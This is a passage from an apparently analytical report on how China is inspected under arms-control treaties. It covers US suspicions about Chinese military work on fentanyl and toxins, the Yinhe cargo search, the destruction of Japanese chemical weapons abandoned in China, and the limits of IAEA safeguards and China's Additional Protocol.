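The U.S. Department of State wrote in 2024 that scientists at a Chinese military research institute had expressed interest in military uses of such drugs, and that other institutions were doing military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. In 2022 it had described work to synthesise and test drug-based agents, and studies at military medical institutions that characterised families of potent toxins. The public reports do not identify a specific weapon, production site or munition test. For Iran, by contrast, the department cited leaked documents in its 2024 report on grenades designed to spread an anaesthetic. The classified versions may contain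 more evidence against China.

Military doctors have good reasons to study poisons, and the Convention allows research for protection against them. Whether the Chinese work is legal depends on its purpose, which is hard to infer from a scientific paper. Even a perfect industry declaration would not resolve this question, because fentanyl is not a scheduled chemical. China would have to list a laboratory in its declaration of weapons sites only if the laboratory's main purpose were to develop weapons.

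In November 2023, when American diplomats raised the possible development of fentanyl as an aerosol, Chinese officials said that China does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. Their answer left open what China's military laboratories are doing. In 2021, China joined Iran, Russia and Syria in opposing a decision that spraying such drugs is not a legitimate method of law enforcement. The decision passed by 85 votes to 10. The four countries argued that the Convention lets each state choose its own law enforcement methods, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals suit the purpose. This legal argument is not evidence that China has a weapon, but it would protect the option of having one.

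Beijing has not been eager to discuss the subject. It postponed a bilateral meeting in 2020 for "technical reasons" and cancelled a new date in early 2022, before the two sides met in November 2023. The wording of the finding was identical in the 2022 and 2024 reports. The U.S. State Department's general compliance report (2025) has no chemical weapons chapter on China, but according to The Washington Times (2025), it repeats Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins's warning about the research, which she had delivered at an OPCW conference in November.

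The OPCW relies on a laboratory at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences to help analyse samples from inspections. It designated the laboratory in 2007, and in 2021 the US Commerce Department imposed sanctions on the academy.

### The inspection nobody requests

On paper, a member of the Convention can pursue suspicions like these by requesting a challenge inspection. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours of the request. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country.

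Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can't refuse the inspection. It must provide access within the requested site and make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. As in a routine inspection, it may protect sensitive equipment and information, so the two sides would probably spend much of the visit negotiating over particular rooms and files.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. The State Department's stated policy is to try diplomacy first. The risks probably deter members too. The accuser has to name a place, which may reveal how it got its information. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government has cleaned up in time, that government can claim to have been cleared. It can also request an inspection in return.

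Even very strong suspicions have not led to a request for a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questioned the choice of one target.

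Washington has not used the procedure against Russia, Iran or Syria either, so the absence of a request against China is little reason to think that its evidence on China is weak. The procedure is also poorly suited to the current concern, because inspectors who found fentanyl in a military laboratory might still be unable to tell what it was for. They could have learned more at the drug factory, where they mainly needed to establish what the plant made and how much.

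China has accepted hundreds of inspections of sites that it declared. But because challenge inspections have never been used, it has never had to open an undeclared military site at a few hours' notice to address another government's suspicion that it was cheating.

### The *Yinhe*

The nearest thing to a challenge inspection of China took place at sea, before the Convention was in force. In the summer of 1993, American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Thiodiglycol is a mustard gas ingredient that is now on Schedule 2, and the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) described thionyl chloride as a key ingredient of nerve gas.

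China denied it. American ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* around the Persian Gulf while diplomats looked for a port that would take it. China eventually agreed to a Saudi-led search at Dammam, Saudi Arabia, which began on 28 August. By 2 September Chinese officials were saying that all the cargo bound for Iran was clean, but the State Department replied that the inspection needed several more days (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

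On 4 September the State Department conceded that a search of the ship's 600 containers had found no evidence of the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. John Tkacik, then a China specialist in the department's intelligence bureau, later recalled that the supposedly "solid gold" intelligence had gone straight to the President. He said in *Spy vs. Spy* (2018), from ADST's archive of American diplomats' recollections, that the suspect container held toys, ballpoint pens and "a lot of anodyne stuff". The ship's owner demanded $12.93 million in compensation. Washington refused, saying that China had consented to the search and had known beforehand that the United States would accept no liability.

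One ship can't show how often American accusations are wrong. Few accusations against China have been tested so clearly, though, and this one proved wrong even though officials were confident enough to take it to the President. The State Department had also in effect dropped the charge of an undeclared stockpile by 2011. But the suspicion in the 1991 study that China had a chemical weapons programme at some point was correct, and China's own enforcement cases show that some of its companies did try to sell sensitive goods to Iran. American suspicions about general patterns have proved more accurate than claims about a particular cargo or stockpile. The concern about fentanyl and toxins is still a general suspicion, and Washington has not publicly identified a weapon or a place where inspectors could look for one.

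## Japanese chemical weapons abandoned in China

Japanese troops used chemical weapons during their invasion of China, and at the end of the Second World War they left huge numbers of unused ones behind, many of them underground or in rivers. Japan now has to destroy them, and OPCW inspectors check the work. Nearly a quarter of the inspections that Beijing had counted in its own favour by April 2023 concerned these abandoned weapons.

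### Who declares, who pays and who gives access

The Convention covers chemical weapons that a state left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other's consent. Both states must declare them. The treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives each state 30 days after joining to report what it knows about the weapons' location, type, quantity and condition, and about how they got there. If the host finds more later, it has 180 days to report them. The OPCW inspects the finds and, if necessary, establishes which state left them.

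The abandoning state must provide all the money, experts and facilities needed to destroy the weapons. The host state must provide only "appropriate cooperation". The annex does not define that phrase, but it must at least include access to the sites, because the weapons cannot be dug up without it.

This arrangement is unusual because two governments with opposite interests report on the same munitions. Japan pays for the clean-up, so China benefits from a high count and Japan from a low one. Because each has a reason to catch the other's mistakes, the number of declared munitions is probably more reliable than most figures states report about themselves.

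The annex also allows the host, alone or together with the abandoning state, to ask the OPCW's Executive Council to change the deadlines. This clause gives the abandoning state no right to ask on its own. The extensions China complains about are usually part of plans it helped to write.

### The memorandum and the rival estimates

China first raised the issue in 1987 at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and in 1990 asked Japan to resolve it, according to Japan's Foreign Ministry. Japanese teams began surveying sites in 1991. The title of a Chinese paper from February 1992, listed among the Conference on Disarmament's documents, still referred only to "a foreign state".

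The two governments signed a memorandum in Beijing on 30 July 1999. Japan accepted the duties of the abandoning state, both for weapons already confirmed as Japanese and for any confirmed later. According to a Japanese summary, FAS's *Signing of the Memorandum of Understanding between Japan and China* (1999), Japan would obey Chinese law and, in principle, Chinese environmental standards. The two sides would jointly decide where to put the plants, and experts from both would choose the technology. It was reasonable for China to keep this much control over work with mustard gas near its villages, but the terms also meant that Japan could move only as fast as the two bureaucracies could agree.

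Nobody knew how many weapons there were. In December 1999 the Japanese government estimated about 700,000 from joint surveys, according to FAS's *Budget for the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (1999). The Chinese figure is two million. Philstar's *Japanese chemical weapons abandoned in China to be destroyed* (2014) gives it as two million tonnes, almost certainly an error for munitions, since the same article puts the largest site at 330,000 pieces. Japan's estimate later fell. *Development of the ACW projects*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, reports 47,000 munitions recovered and another 300,000 to 400,000 still in the ground.

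After 25 years of digging, Japan had declared 183,133 items by the end of February 2026, about 26% of its own 1999 estimate and 9% of the Chinese one. The true total may be much lower than either government thought, or most of the weapons may still be undiscovered.

People still find the abandoned weapons by accident. In August 2003, workers on a building site in Qiqihar, a city in Heilongjiang Province, dug up drums of mustard gas. One person died and more than 40 others were injured. The memorandum provided for Japanese compensation after accidents during destruction work, which this was not, so officials had to negotiate a response. On 20 October, President Hu Jintao told Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi that officials had agreed on one. China's Foreign Ministry says the abandoned weapons have caused more than 2,000 Chinese casualties since the war.

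### From the ground to the furnace

When a builder in Heilongjiang uncovers a rusty shell, Chinese authorities put it in temporary storage and inform Japan. The shell is classed as a "possible" abandoned chemical weapon until experts from both countries decide whether it is Japanese and whether it contains a chemical agent. Japan's duty under the Convention does not cover ordinary explosive shells, though some sites contain few of them. *Japanese delegation shocked by hazards of chemical weapons left by invading army* (Xing and Meng, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, reports that more than 20,000 chemical munitions made up 97% of the wartime munitions unearthed at a burial site in Mudanjiang.

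Confirming a find can take a long time. In the 2022 joint plan, Japan promised only to do its best to finish checking, by the end of 2023, the stored finds that China had already reported.

If the experts confirm the shell, Japan declares it to the OPCW. Workers pack and seal it, then move it to a storehouse that inspectors can visit. By April 2003 the two governments had accepted eight initial inspections of such stores, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *化学兵器禁止条約運用検討会議* (2003), a paper for that year's review of the Convention. The OPCW's staff also wanted to see shells before workers sealed them, so Japan and China let inspectors attend excavations, before Japan had declared the shells.

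The shell then goes to a destruction plant. Japan brought mobile destruction units to the storehouses because moving leaking munitions across China would have been slow and dangerous. The first began work in Nanjing in October 2010. Another started in Harbin in May 2019 and had destroyed 3,582 items by 2022, despite a two-year halt during the pandemic.

The largest site is Haerbaling, in Jilin Province, where the Japanese army left so many weapons that Japan built permanent facilities. Recovery there resumed in November 2012, and destruction began in December 2014. In October 2022 Japan started using new chambers with 12 times the capacity of the earlier chamber of the same type, according to the Government of Japan's *Japan's Efforts and Progress on the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2023). A separate plant treats the hazardous waste.

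To meet the legal definition of destruction, the operator must convert the agent, in an essentially irreversible way, into something unsuitable for weapons and make the shell itself unusable. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China* explains that sea dumping, burial and open-pit burning do not count.

Japan reports the shell as destroyed, and the OPCW verifies the report. Inspectors made 14 visits to these facilities in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), while Japan was destroying roughly 30,000 items a year. That is more than 2,000 items per visit, so inspectors can't be watching every shell and presumably rely heavily on records.

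### Four missed deadlines

The Convention gave Japan ten years, until April 2007, to destroy the weapons, and allowed an extension of at most five more. Japan had destroyed none by April 2007. AP (2005) reported that in December 2005 Japan and China were still negotiating over a body to oversee the future plant in Jilin. Japan explained in 2003 that Haerbaling had harsh winters and was far from existing roads. Workers had finished an access road only in October 2002.

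By April 2012 the mobile unit in Nanjing had been running for 18 months, and trial destruction at Haerbaling was still more than two years away. Japan's Cabinet Office blamed the slow progress on the condition of the munitions, which had corroded, leaked or bent out of shape and might still explode. It added that even European countries had little experience of destroying long-buried chemical weapons quickly. The Executive Council took a separate decision on the Japanese weapons in February 2012, and Japan and China signed a second memorandum that April.

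Japanese officials then aimed to finish Haerbaling by 2022. When work began there, the Chinese foreign ministry said progress was "still lagging far behind the plan" and asked Japan for more staff and materials, Rappler reported. One plan covered weapons in storehouses elsewhere up to 2016, and another covered the years after. In the later plan, the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *中華人民共和国において日本が遺棄した化学兵器の２０１６年より後の廃棄計画*, Japan undertook to make its best efforts to destroy by 2022 all weapons declared and stored by the end of 2016.

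Japan missed that target too and blamed the pandemic, which had stopped both digging and destruction. China counts four missed deadlines, presumably 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022, and gives much the same reason for all of them. China Daily blamed "insufficient attention and input from the Japanese side" and Japan's failure to provide full and accurate information on where its army had left the weapons.

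Japan rejects the charge of neglect. It had spent about €3.1 billion by the end of the 2021 fiscal year and budgeted a further €488 million for 2022. The total is more than €50,000 for each item destroyed by March 2023, although much of the money went on plants that would continue to operate. Japan says it gave China all the information it had on burial sites: military records in 1993, material on arsenals and depots in 2005, and six interviews with former soldiers in 2006 and 2007. It argues that there is little more information to find after more than 70 years.

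Both governments have a point. Japan's spending is hard to reconcile with simple evasion, and the pandemic did stop the work. But Japan's own figures also support China's complaint about resources. Japan destroyed 23,800 items at Haerbaling in the eight years to March 2023, and more than 83,000 across China in the next three years, with the large chambers running. If extra equipment could make that much difference, Japan could probably have gone faster by installing it before 2022. How much Chinese approvals delayed the work is harder to judge, because neither government says much about them.

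### The 2027 plan and the position in 2026

The current deadline, the end of 2027, covers only some of the weapons. Under the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons*, which China and Japan agreed, Japan plans to finish by then at Haerbaling and its nearby stores, and to destroy all weapons that were in storehouses elsewhere and declared by the end of 2022. At several other burial sites, including Jiamusi and Hunchun, Japan promised only to draw up an excavation plan by the end of 2023 and do its best to carry it out. Destruction at Liaoyuan, in Jilin province, was due to start in early 2026, with no completion date.

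Five sets of official figures show the pace. They come from the OPCW (2017), the Government of Japan, the Japanese delegation to the OPCW, the Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands, and *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MICHII Rokuichiro* (Michii, 2026), which is Japan's latest report to the Executive Council. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Date | Found or declared | Destroyed | Awaiting destruction |
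|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | About 56,000 | About 46,000 | About 10,000 |
| March 2023 | 98,293 | 65,894 | 32,399 |
| October 2024 | About 142,000 | Nearly 112,000 | About 30,000 |
| August 2025 | 163,714 | About 133,659 | About 30,000 |
| February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 |

Japan has destroyed about 82% of what it has declared. But the number awaiting destruction has hardly changed since 2023, because crews dig up weapons about as fast as the plants destroy them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives the same total of items destroyed for the end of January, but only 174,417 declared. Japan therefore declared almost 9,000 more in February without reporting any destroyed. Winter may explain that, since much of the outdoor work in northern China stops then.

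At the recent rate of about 30,000 items a year, Japan could clear the present backlog by the spring of 2027. Whether it can meet the deadline at Haerbaling depends on how many items are still buried there. At least 60,025 of the declared items came from other places, so Haerbaling can have yielded at most about 123,000 by February 2026. If the old estimate of 330,000 is right, more than 200,000 remain there, which would take about seven more years to clear at that rate. The estimate dates from before most of the digging and may well be too high, but Japan will miss the deadline unless it is far too high.

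At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, China's delegation warned of a fifth missed deadline and said Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% this year, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). The delegation's head, Shen Bo, presented what he called a "responsibility list" for Japan, asking for a better attitude, more resources and faster action. 邵 (2026) reported in *中方敦促日本尽快销毁在华遗弃化学武器* that more than 100 delegates, including Americans, from over 40 countries attended the event.

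The OPCW's language is milder. In March its Executive Council urged Japan to make "the fullest possible effort" to finish as early as possible, and in the same paragraph recalled China's duty to cooperate. A further extension would again involve both governments, since under the 2022 plan they agree on any adjustment and then submit it to the Council for approval.

The work remains dangerous. On 26 May 2026, a shell leaked gas in Jilin and injured two Japanese workers, according to Washinmura's *Two Japanese Injured Handling Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (2026). They received care in China for three days before going home.

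### Openness as the injured party

China has given foreigners access to sites holding abandoned Japanese chemical weapons, though this alone does not prove that it is open to inspectors. Japanese crews have worked in its north-eastern provinces for decades. OPCW teams now come more than once a month on average, and in the early years they saw munitions before Japan had declared them. China has also invited ambassadors. In September 2026 the OPCW's Director-General and envoys from 12 countries finished a six-day visit to sites in Jilin, the seventh by an Executive Council delegation since 2013, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026). In November the Chinese military's website, 中国军网, published *还我净土* (2026), a documentary with footage from inside the destruction sites.

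But a government that allowed visits only when it stood to gain would have allowed these too. Japan pays for the destruction, Chinese land becomes safer, and every visitor sees evidence of Japanese war crimes. The *Global Times* article said that China invites the delegations to help the OPCW supervise the destruction, which means supervising Japan. A Japanese civic group that toured the Mudanjiang site in October 2026 blamed its own government afterward. None of these visitors learned anything about China's own weapons from looking at Japanese shells from the 1940s, so the visits are almost no help in judging whether China would be as welcoming if its own conduct were in question.

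Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, said that China had made "enormous concessions" by letting Japan destroy the weapons on Chinese territory. This claim has some merit, since the work is hazardous and brings foreign officials into border provinces for years at a time. A government that objected to foreign inspectors on principle would have found the arrangement hard to accept. Yet refusing access would have broken China's own duty to cooperate and given Japan a good excuse for delay.

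On-site inspections of the abandoned weapons stopped during the pandemic, and the OPCW could carry out only a virtual inspection of Haerbaling in 2022. Inspectors did not return in person until April 2023, although others had visited Chinese chemical plants in 2022. It is unclear from Japan's account who decided on the suspension. Access lapsed even though China wanted the world to see these sites, which shows that practical obstacles can keep inspectors out when a country is not trying to hide anything.

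The Chinese military has a part in the project, which makes the case look stronger than it is. An arms control official from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, joined a virtual visit for foreign delegates in 2022, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2022). This does not show that inspectors enter working bases. Even if some of the storehouses are on military land, the inspectors go there to see Japanese munitions, and the Convention's rules on abandoned weapons give them no reason to look at anything else.

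The project does show that China can manage a long foreign presence at dangerous sites. Its officials have had to store thousands of unstable munitions, agree with Japan on what each one is, and receive inspectors year after year. These skills are useful for any inspection regime, because a government without them might fail to host inspectors properly even if it had nothing to hide.

The dispute also shows what China expects when another state has to make a declaration. China wants stronger monitoring by the OPCW, and in November 2026 its defence ministry was still demanding accurate information on burial sites, as Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reported. The Convention supports this demand by requiring Japan to report all relevant information available to it. But by 2011 China had still given Washington no information about its own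 suspected transfer of chemical agents.

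## Inspection by invitation: IAEA safeguards in China

China must declare every chemical plant above a set size, but it can leave any nuclear facility off the list it gives the IAEA.

### Why the five are exempt

Safeguards are meant to catch a state moving nuclear material from reactors and fuel plants into bombs. Countries without nuclear weapons promise in the NPT not to do this, so their safeguards cover all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons programmes, and the treaty does not stop them from moving their own uranium from a power company to a warhead factory.

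Other countries objected that inspections would take up their companies' time and might expose industrial secrets, while American or Soviet competitors faced neither problem. The five therefore offered to open some civilian facilities to inspection to confirm that they would gain no commercial advantage from their exemption, as the Australian Parliament explained in a report on the safeguards system. According to Hiroshima for Peace, some states without nuclear weapons still find the arrangement unfair and want safeguards on more facilities in the five.

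China was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to offer to place facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Safeguards*. It made the offer in 1985, seven years before it joined the NPT. China's Foreign Ministry describes the offer as covering "its civilian nuclear facilities", which sounds like all of them, but the agreement China signed in 1988 covers only "certain" ones.

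### How the agreement works

The IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) sets out the terms of the agreement, which took effect on 18 September 1989. The IAEA may select any facility on China's list, and safeguards apply only to material in the facilities it selects. If the IAEA has not selected a listed reactor, the agreement does not require China to report on its fuel, and no inspectors go there.

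Once the IAEA selects a facility, China must report all the nuclear material there within 30 days of the end of the month. It must also describe the facility's layout, how the material moves through it and how staff measure the material. It then reports each month's changes in stock within 30 days of the month's end, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking.

Inspectors check these reports much as an auditor checks a company's books. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. The books should show 500 + 200 − 150 = 550 kg. If a stocktaking finds 548 kg, inspectors have to decide whether the missing 2 kg is measurement error or somebody has secretly removed uranium. They can examine the plant's records, make their own measurements and use surveillance equipment. If China's explanations don't satisfy them, they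 can ask for a special inspection.

China has some control over how the IAEA carries out inspections. Inspectors need its approval, and it can require the IAEA to read sensitive design documents in China instead of taking them to Vienna. States without nuclear weapons have similar rights, so these terms are not a sign of unusual secrecy.

China's right to withdraw material and facilities sets the agreement apart. China can take material out of a selected facility by notifying the IAEA of the date, the quantity and the composition. Safeguards end when the material leaves, and China does not have to say where it is going. China can also remove a whole facility from the list. It normally gives advance notice but need not in "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

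Under its safeguards agreement, China can lawfully move safeguarded uranium into a bomb programme if it submits a correctly completed notice, unless a foreign supplier's terms forbid it. The same move by Japan or Brazil would be among the gravest possible breaches of the NPT. Inspectors therefore have a much narrower task in China than in other countries. They look for withdrawals that China has not reported.

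China's list of facilities can't be incomplete in the way a chemical declaration can, because no rule requires it to include any particular facility. China's reports on a selected facility can be wrong or late, but outsiders probably wouldn't find out. The IAEA may publish only summary information about the nuclear material, and only if its board decides to and China consents.

### An Additional Protocol without access

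China signed its Additional Protocol on 31 December 1998 and brought it into force on 28 March 2002, according to the IAEA's treaty register. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, points out that China was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to do so. But China's protocol leaves out most of the provisions that make the standard one useful for finding undeclared activity.

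The standard Additional Protocol requires a state to report on things that ordinary safeguards miss, such as uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors checking that the report is complete must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting an undeclared location, but some visits within declared nuclear facilities require as little as two hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

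*A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) compares the five texts article by article. The table lists its findings on China.

| Subject | Standard protocol | China's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Government-backed fuel research that uses no nuclear material | The state reports it | Omitted |
| Buildings on nuclear sites | The state describes each one | Omitted |
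| Manufacture of specialised nuclear equipment | The state reports each location | Only work for or with states without nuclear weapons |
| Uranium mines and concentration plants | The state reports location, status and capacity | Only work for or with states without nuclear weapons |
| Imports of specialised equipment | The state confirms them if the IAEA asks | Omitted |
| Plans for the next ten years | The state reports them | Only work for or with states without nuclear weapons |
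| Visits to check for undeclared activity | Allowed | Omitted |
| Environmental sampling over wide areas | Allowed | Omitted |

If a Chinese factory makes centrifuge parts for South Korea, China reports the work, and the IAEA can compare that report with what South Korea has told it. China does not have to report the same work if the parts are for a Chinese enrichment plant. The protocol therefore mainly helps the IAEA detect secret programmes in other countries and adds very little to what inspectors know about China.

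The information in China's reports is probably more useful than Uribe and colleagues thought. They believed that China's gesture of cooperation did more good than the information, much of which other countries already report themselves. But inspectors can compare two reports of the same deal, and a sale that appears only in China's report would give them a reason to question the buyer.

The other four states also narrowed their protocols, to different degrees. Britain and France limit most of their reporting to work connected with states without nuclear weapons. The British protocol, for example, covers uranium mines only if they produce for such a state (UK government, 2024). But both countries allow some visits, while Russia, like China, allows none.

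The United States accepted the whole standard text but added an exclusion for activities of "direct national security significance", which it can invoke without giving a reason. Uribe and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, praised the American protocol as an example to others but conceded that the exclusion could in theory block these visits entirely. Even so, the American, British and French texts show that a nuclear-weapon state can protect its secrets without ruling out every visit in advance. China could have asked for an exclusion like the American one but chose a protocol that provides for no visits.

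### Thirty facilities offered, two inspected

By April 2026 China had offered 30 facilities for IAEA safeguards, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They include pressurised water reactors (the most common type of power reactor), a heavy water reactor, research reactors, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, an enrichment plant and a production line for fuel elements.

The IAEA applies safeguards at very few of the facilities on China's list. In 2024 it applied them at one power reactor and one enrichment plant, according to IAEA annual report figures that Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) reproduces. If the list was about as long then as it is now, that was roughly one facility in 15.

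The power reactor is probably the high-temperature demonstration reactor at Shidaowan, in Shandong, because China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the IAEA selected it. An ordinary reactor holds its fuel in large assemblies, which inspectors can count and identify by serial number. This one uses a huge number of small fuel balls that move through the core, so inspectors needed a new method, which China and the IAEA developed together. The choice fits the IAEA's stated practice in nuclear-weapon states, where it considers whether selecting a facility could give it useful experience with new methods or advanced equipment. That experience would help inspectors if a country without nuclear weapons built a similar reactor.

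For 2024, the IAEA reported no sign that any of the five nuclear-weapon states had withdrawn safeguarded material without declaring it. It concluded that the material in selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. In China, this conclusion covers only two facilities, not the other 28 on the list or anything that China has kept off it.

The IAEA does not publish how often it inspects each of the five nuclear-weapon states, but some of their governments do. France reported ten visits in 2024, which took 61 person-days, and Britain's nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its annual report for that year. China's 2026 account of its safeguards gives no figure, although the government publishes an exact count of its chemical inspections. The number is probably small, and publishing it would look bad even though the IAEA decides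 how often to inspect.

The share of China's civilian industry on the list is harder to determine. If the 30 include at least two research reactors and one of each of the other types, at most 24 can be pressurised water reactors. A June 2025 map from WNTI (2025) shows 26 of these, operating or planned, at four sites alone: Hongyanhe, Tianwan, Fuqing and Yangjiang. China may be leaving many reactors off the list, or counting several as one facility. Its reference to "a heavy water reactor" is slight evidence of the second, since the Qinshan site has two.

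The enrichment industry is easier to judge. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation runs large civilian plants at Lanzhou, Hanzhong and Emeishan, according to Zhang's *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (2023). China's list includes only one enrichment plant. It also includes no fast reactor and no plant for recovering plutonium from used fuel, although China has built both, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (2026).

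### Hanzhong and the Russian centrifuges

The enrichment plant under safeguards is almost certainly the one at Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province, where China installed centrifuges from Russia. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges can produce uranium for power station fuel or, with much further enrichment, for bombs.

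China decided in the early 1990s to buy Russian centrifuges because its own centrifuge project at Hanzhong had worked badly. By 2018 the site had four Russian-supplied facilities with a total capacity of 1.5 million separative work units a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant* (2018). A separative work unit measures the effort needed to enrich uranium. About 5,000 units are enough to turn natural uranium into 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, roughly enough for one simple bomb. Hanzhong could therefore, in principle, have produced enough for about 300 bombs a year, so a seller of such equipment has good reason to want proof of how the buyer uses it.

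In most countries, a seller can rely on the safeguards that the buyer already has to accept, but a seller to China needs a separate promise. Under Article 22 of its safeguards agreement, China notifies the IAEA of another agreement that requires safeguards on certain material, and the IAEA then applies them if China asks.

China can put other material under safeguards in place of what a supplier sold. Suppose a foreign company sells China 100 tonnes of natural uranium on condition that it stays under safeguards. China can use that uranium anywhere if it puts another 100 tonnes of natural uranium under safeguards. Article 22 requires only that the substitute be at least equivalent in quantity and composition. This keeps as much material under inspection as China promised, but the supplier can't tell from it where its own uranium went.

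The most likely explanation for the inspections at Hanzhong is that Russia required them as a condition of sale. The IAEA also had reason to want them, because it had few other places to learn how to inspect Russian centrifuges. Russia had no facilities under safeguards in 2009, according to Uribe and colleagues.

But not every plant with Russian centrifuges is on the list. A Russian centrifuge plant with a capacity of 500,000 units a year started up at Lanzhou in 2001, according to World Nuclear News' *China launches new uranium enrichment centrifuges*. If the one plant that China mentions is Hanzhong, Lanzhou is missing, even though its centrifuges came from the same seller. Perhaps the Lanzhou sale had no such condition, or China met the condition with material at Hanzhong.

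Russia has also lost leverage as China has begun making its own centrifuges. In 2018 China National Nuclear Corporation announced that it had added centrifuges of its own design at Hanzhong. In 2023 it completed two more large plants, at least one of them at Emeishan. No foreign seller can attach conditions to Chinese-made machines, so the safeguarded share of China's enrichment capacity will probably fall unless China offers more plants for inspection.

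Uranium sellers can still set terms, as Australia does. It requires a treaty-level assurance that a nuclear-weapon state will use Australian uranium only for peaceful purposes and that IAEA safeguards will cover it, according to the Australian foreign ministry's page *Australia's network of nuclear cooperation agreements*. But the IAEA has selected only two Chinese facilities for inspection, so inspectors can't be regularly checking Australian uranium wherever it goes in China. For uranium in an unselected reactor, "cover" can mean at most that the IAEA could choose to inspect the reactor, or that equivalent material is under safeguards somewhere else.

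### China and the other four

The next table compares the five states. The facility counts for 2024 come from Hiroshima Prefecture, and the descriptions of access from Uribe and colleagues.

| State | What the IAEA may choose from | Under safeguards in 2024 | Visits to check for undeclared activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Facilities that China lists, 30 in 2026 | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
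| France | 17 facilities | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Some |
| Russia | Facilities that Russia lists | 1 storage site | None |
| United Kingdom | All civilian material, with national security exceptions | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage sites | Some |
| United States | Everything without direct national security significance | 1 storage site | Broad, but subject to the security exclusion |

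China looks ordinary if one counts only the facilities under safeguards. It had two, more than Russia or the United States and one fewer than France or Britain. But the IAEA selected about 7% of the facilities China offered, compared with 18% of those France offered. A percentage for the United States would mean little, since its offer covers nearly its whole civilian nuclear industry, including hundreds of buildings that the IAEA does not want to inspect.

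The larger difference is that the IAEA can choose to inspect almost any civilian site in Britain and the United States, but in China it can choose only from those the government has decided to list. France is a special case because Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, already covers all its civilian material, and the IAEA's visits are additional. China has no regional inspectorate that does the same. Britain lost Euratom's inspections when it left the EU, but IAEA inspectors still came often.

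All five nuclear-weapon states are lightly inspected compared with India. India never joined the NPT, but it agreed to place the civilian facilities it designates under safeguards. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 lists 16 safeguarded facilities in India and ten in the five nuclear-weapon states together. The five have far larger nuclear industries, so the gap must come from their agreements and the IAEA's choices.

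### Which limits are China's

The small number of inspections is mostly the IAEA's decision. China has offered 28 more facilities than the IAEA was inspecting in 2024. The agreement allows the IAEA to select them, but it has little reason to, because inspecting them would take inspectors' time away from countries that have promised never to build nuclear weapons, where a discovery would matter far more. The preamble to China's agreement also says that the IAEA should spend no more on carrying out the agreement than its purpose requires.

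The figure of two facilities is therefore not fair evidence that China keeps inspectors out. If China added 20 more ordinary power reactors to its list, the IAEA would probably inspect none of them. The longer list would still have some value, because the IAEA could choose among the reactors without warning China far in advance.

China is responsible for the gaps in the list. The IAEA can't select the enrichment plants at Lanzhou and Emeishan if China doesn't offer them, or a reprocessing plant that isn't listed, though it selected that kind of facility in France. More money for the IAEA would not change this. It also wouldn't give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites, because China negotiated an Additional Protocol that doesn't provide for visits.

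China has also helped the IAEA in ways that don't involve opening more sites. It joined the agency's programme for developing inspection tools in 2007, analyses samples for its laboratory network and runs a joint training centre with the agency. This work costs China money and improves inspections in other countries, but China has been less willing to widen the IAEA's choice of sites at home.

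## A voluntary report that stopped: civil plutonium

From 1998 to 2017, China publicly reported its civil plutonium stock. It stopped reporting at about the time the stock probably began to grow from kilograms to tonnes. By 2026 the stock may have reached 4 to 5 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

### Why stocks matter

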